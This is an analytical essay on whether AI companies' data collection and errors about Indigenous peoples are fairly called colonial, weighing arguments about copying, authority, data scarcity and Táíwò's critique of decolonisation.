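*Terra nullius* is Latin for land that belongs to no one. Britain treated Australia this way although hundreds of First Nations lived there, and Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine only in 1992, in a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders. An article in Startup Daily compares AI companies' collection of data to this doctrine and cites the Mabo case as proof that people can overturn such claims. In a study of Māori data sovereignty, Ruckstuhl reports that some scholars use *datum nullius* for data treated as a blank slate. Speaking to Axios, Couldry made a similar comparison and described the attitude as "it's just out there. We can just take it."

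The comparison is weak for most of the web, because the law recognises owners there. Novelists and newspapers hold copyright, and the online forum Reddit has sued an AI company over scraping. The comparison is much stronger for traditional knowledge. Copyright usually requires an identifiable author and expires some decades after that author's death, so a story that a people has passed down for centuries usually has no owner under copyright law. The people who keep the story are in much the same position as people whose land had no owner under British law.

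The comparison also fits the history of some countries better than others. In New Zealand the Crown signed a treaty with Māori chiefs, so the complaint there is more often about broken promises than about land being treated as empty. Kumar warns that "digital terra nullius" can be too metaphorical or too determinist, and thinks it is useful only when tied to a particular place and time.

### Does copying take anything away?

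When a company copies a song, the singers still have it, unlike a family who can no longer farm their field because a settler has fenced it. This is a serious objection to the claim about taking, because dispossession was what made colonial seizure so destructive. Even *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, the introduction to MIT Technology Review's 2022 series on AI colonialism, accepts that saying the AI industry repeats colonial violence would diminish past traumas.

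Copying can still take something away when the value of knowledge depends on who has it. Once anyone can generate a restricted song, it is no longer restricted, and its keepers can't undo that. In Manila Bulletin's *Data sovereignty is youth sovereignty* (2025), the harms include models that remix sacred songs as novelties and location records that expose sacred sites and hunting grounds to trespassers. A community whose map is copied still has the map, but it may lose the use of the land.

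Neither reply applies to facts that a people wants everyone to know, such as Cook's attempt to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu. The complaint about these facts is that chatbots use too little of the record.

Another difficulty with calling the taking of text colonial is that companies took everyone's text, including that of white novelists in London, whose case may involve rudeness or illegality but not colonialism. One difference is the history of collecting from Indigenous peoples without consent, described by UBC Indigenous Initiatives, in which churches, governments and researchers all took part. A novelist chose to publish, whereas the people in a mission's files often had no say at any stage. The claim therefore holds best for restricted knowledge and for records made under colonial rule. It is weaker for a Māori author's blog, unless the blog contains knowledge that also belongs to other people.

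### Who had the right to decide?

Few people dispute that companies make the main decisions about AI without Indigenous peoples. Brian Ritchie, a member of Chapleau Cree First Nation who runs an AI company, told Axios that he had never seen Indigenous people involved in training AI. People disagree about whether this wrongs Indigenous peoples in particular, since the general public doesn't vote on the rules of companies like OpenAI either.

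But the pensioner has a government that can regulate OpenAI and that claims to represent her. Most Indigenous peoples have to rely on a state even though they may contest its authority over them. Ruckstuhl notes that official documents can welcome Indigenous rights while reserving sovereignty, the matter in dispute, for the nation state.

In 2024 a Kenyan government department used AI-generated pictures in a campaign about Maasai culture. According to Kasosi (2025), in *Indigenous Peoples and AI*, the pictures showed men wearing a neck ornament that traditionally only women wear. Kasosi, who is Maasai, calls this a violation of the symbols by which his people mark age, rank and gender. A model trained on better pictures might have put the ornament on a woman, but the department, which belongs to the government of an independent African country, would still have presented Maasai culture to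 the public without Maasai oversight.

The claim about authority therefore doesn't depend on errors or copying. It would apply even to a system trained entirely on lawfully bought books if that system were used to decide which Maasai children needed a social worker. But it assumes that a people, as well as its individual members, can hold rights. Someone who thinks only individuals have rights will consider consent from each person in the data sufficient.

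### Knowledge that lives in a place

The claim about form is the most philosophical of the three. The glossary in Brookings' *AI infrastructure's environmental costs clash with Pacific Island nations' needs* includes an Aboriginal account of Country, a living system of land and obligations. In this account, knowledge exists in doing things together on Country and "not in computers". In *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI*, Bhattacharjee interviews David Gaertner, a scholar at the University of British Columbia, who argues that mass harvesting strips writing of its connection to place and community.

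Suppose a grandmother tells a story at a particular river, in the season for telling it, to a child who will have duties there. A transcript records her words, but not the river, the season or the duties unless somebody writes those down too. Even then, a reader learns only that the duties exist, not how to carry them out.

This is a good reason to think a transcript leaves out much of what the community knows, but not that it destroys that knowledge. Writing also leaves things out, yet Indigenous peoples have used writing and other records for their own purposes. In the position paper, the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista describes how oral tradition and print strengthened each other in Hawaiʻi, and she hopes computing can join them. Gaertner himself cites wampum, belts of shell beads on which Indigenous nations in North America recorded histories and alliances. The belts stored information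 outside anyone's head, although reading them depended on a community's memory and performance.

The strongest version of the claim would also apply to Te Hiku's transcripts and the Hawaiian lesson planner. The position paper doesn't go that far, since its guidelines describe computation as a cultural material that peoples can use to express their values.

A more modest version of this claim could be true. Kasosi fears that distorted images disrupt how elders pass knowledge to young people. If children ask a chatbot because it is quicker than asking their grandmother, their relationship with her could weaken even when the chatbot is right. No study described so far has measured this. The effect would also result from how people use the system, and a community could partly prevent it by building tools that send children back to their elders.

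### The same errors without a coloniser

AI works poorly for many peoples whom its builders never colonised. Gilaki is spoken in Iran, which was never an American colony, yet almost none of the web documents that a detector first labelled as Gilaki were in that language. Models also predict British spellings less well than American ones, although Britain colonised America. The amount of available text could easily explain both results.

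Defenders of the colonial account can reply that the colonial relationship may exist within a single country, as in Kenya. That is sometimes right. But if every minority with a poorly documented language counts as colonised, "colonial" means little more than "poorly documented" and no longer explains the problem.

A better reply is that colonisation may have caused the shortage of text. Suppose a researcher compared many peoples and fitted this equation:

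error rate = a − b × log₁₀(documents) + c × colonised

where "colonised" is 1 or 0, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the comparison. If the amount of text explains everything, c is 0. Say that b is 10 percentage points, that one people has 1,000,000 documents, and that a colonised people has 10,000. The difference in errors is

10 × (6 − 4) = 20 points

even with c at 0. An engineer could conclude that colonisation has no effect. But if the second people has so few documents because colonial schools punished children for speaking their language, colonisation caused all 20 points. It simply did so by way of the missing text. New Zealand's adjustment for family income raised the same problem.

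In this invented case, both sides are right about the cause. More documents would close the gap whatever caused it, which supports the engineers. The history is relevant to who should write and pay for the documents.

A lack of effort can have causes too. Michael Sherbert, the Algonquin fellow at Queen's University, told Axios that consulting Indigenous communities is slow and costly, and that American companies fear falling behind Chinese ones. If that explains the lack of effort, companies know roughly what work is needed and have decided it isn't worth the delay. "Lack of effort" describes that decision accurately but doesn't settle who was entitled to set the priorities.

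### Does the word help to fix anything?

A school that calls a chatbot "colonial" might mean that it invents words, that it tells history from the American government's side, or that nobody consulted the community. A company could respond by collecting more Indigenous text, which might fix the invented words but make the lack of consultation worse.

One of Mohamed and colleagues' own examples shows how a narrower description of the problem can be more useful. American hospitals chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that used predicted costs as a proxy for need, and it turned away Black patients more often than white ones. An engineer who is told that cost is a bad measure of illness knows what to fix first, but would still have to find that fault if told only that the system continues racial oppression. The history still helps explain why less money was spent on Black patients,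 and it gives reason to suspect similar proxies elsewhere.

The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* argues more broadly against using the language of empire to describe technology companies. People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, but users often have to be told that a company is harvesting their data. Users also get real pleasure and convenience in return, and more than half of Americans have money in the stock market, where technology companies are among the largest. The essay concludes that talk of empire adds little to the analysis, although the word can mobilise people against real injustices.

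These points are strong objections to the claim that every phone user is colonised. They are much weaker when applied to people who lost land to the state that now holds their records. Māori broadcasters did not need anyone to tell them that OpenAI had used recordings of their language. Mohamed and colleagues also anticipate part of the criticism, warning that dividing the world into the powerful and the oppressed can oversimplify people's lives.

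### Táíwò's warning

In *Against decolonisation*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian-born philosopher at Cornell University, raises a different objection, that the idea of decolonisation has become a catch-all. According to a review by Nyamnjoh (2024), Táíwò accepts decolonisation as political and economic self-government. He rejects its extension to culture and thought, where he takes it to mean giving up everything with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past".

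Táíwò considers this demand condescending because it treats an African who adopts an idea from elsewhere as the victim of a colonised mind, when that person may have examined the idea and found it good. He also denies that modern ideas belong to Europe. He told Times Higher Education that African returnees led the Christian missions that first brought modernity to West Africa, and that colonialism then "subverted" it.

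Táíwò writes about Africa, so applying his argument to Indigenous peoples and AI is an inference, but it fits some cases. Anyone who calls machine learning an inherently Western way of knowing has to explain Te Hiku's engineers, who train models because they want their language to survive. Telling them that they have absorbed the coloniser's thinking would deny their ability to judge for themselves, which the colonial account is supposed to defend.

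Nyamnjoh thinks Táíwò's main opponents exist but that he misidentifies them in his book. The writers Táíwò criticises most openly, Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o and Kwasi Wiredu, don't ask Africans to shut out foreign ideas. His real opponents, including the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, appear mostly in footnotes. Ndlovu-Gatsheni argues that political independence left Africa inside a colonial world order, so Africans also need to establish Africa as a place where people produce authoritative knowledge.

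In the AI literature, Mohamed and colleagues describe one kind of decolonisation that rejects imitation of the West in every part of life, and another that keeps existing knowledge and adds to it. The first is close to what Táíwò attacks, but he would have less reason to oppose the second. His objection applies most strongly to the claim that computers destroy Indigenous knowledge. It barely applies to the claim about authority, because a people's control over its own records looks much like the self-government he supports.

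### What each explanation predicts

Making AI systems accurate should solve the problem if the cause is a lack of data and effort, but if the cause is outsiders holding authority, part of the problem should remain even when the systems are accurate.

| Change | If data and effort are the cause | If authority is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Builders improve the model or add good data | Errors shrink and complaints fade | Errors may shrink, but objections remain |
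| A community gains control, with no new data or staff | Errors stay about the same | Objections fade, even if some errors remain |

Evidence from transcription supports the first prediction about errors, since a few hours of recordings greatly improved software for Wardaman. Evidence from writing supports it less, since models made errors in stories set in India even though they mostly had the relevant knowledge. Axios reports that cultural errors persist even though large companies have tried to train on more diverse material, but gives no measurements. An engineer can always answer that the companies haven't done enough yet, so the prediction is hard to refute until somebody says how much would be enough.

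DeepSeek's answers are close to American ones, which fits both explanations. Engineers can point to shared training text, while decolonial critics can ask why text from one part of the world dominates even in China.

The prediction about objections has some support. Te Hiku's complaint about OpenAI's speech model, for example, concerned the right to use Māori data, which a lower error rate would not settle. Sherbert says that misinformation isn't the only problem, because chatbots increasingly shape how people understand their own history and identity. This evidence is thin, because general chatbots are still often wrong about Indigenous peoples, so critics also have many errors to object to. In a clearer test, researchers would show members of a community equally accurate lessons, tell some of them that their own people had approved the lesson and others that nobody had asked their people,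 and compare how many in each group would accept it in their school.

If people still objected to an accurate lesson, that would show that they care about authority, but not that a lack of authority causes errors. The best evidence so far that it does is the update that Te Hiku's language specialists held back.

### From refusal to adoption

Indigenous writers who agree that AI has a colonial side draw different conclusions. The Startup Daily article rejects the idea that First Nations people must assimilate, and looks to generations of resistance for ways to oppose the taking of knowledge. The Manila Bulletin article asks for the power to say yes, no or "not yet", so refusal may be temporary.

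Others would accept AI on conditions. Miacel Spotted Elk reports on a panel where speakers from Norway, Canada, Thailand, the Amazon and elsewhere wanted free, prior and informed consent. They also discussed uses such as climate forecasting. Kasosi calls the use of Indigenous knowledge without consent colonial, yet he says Indigenous peoples are leading the technology's transformation. His examples include a Maasai language project in which elders guide every step.

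The position paper leans further towards building. Its introduction warns that if Indigenous people don't do this work, others will design their worlds for them. Ashley Cordes, a member of the Coquille tribe, argues that communities should seriously consider combining AI with blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to run their own affairs. Several contributors ask whether an AI system could have a place among a people's non-human relatives, with duties on both sides. Whaanga leaves open a colleague's question of whether AI is a revolution or the new coloniser, but he wants Indigenous people involved in setting the global rules.

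None of this shows what most Indigenous people think. The organisers invited participants who already worked, or wanted to work, where Indigenous culture meets digital technology, so people who wanted nothing to do with AI were unlikely to take part. The contributors say they don't speak for their communities.

They also imagined control that other Indigenous people might not welcome. In a short story by Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, Hawaiʻi has regained its independence and requires every visitor to use an AI guide. The state penalises people for speaking languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. In his notes on building such a guide, Running Wolf says the main obstacle is getting enough clean data.
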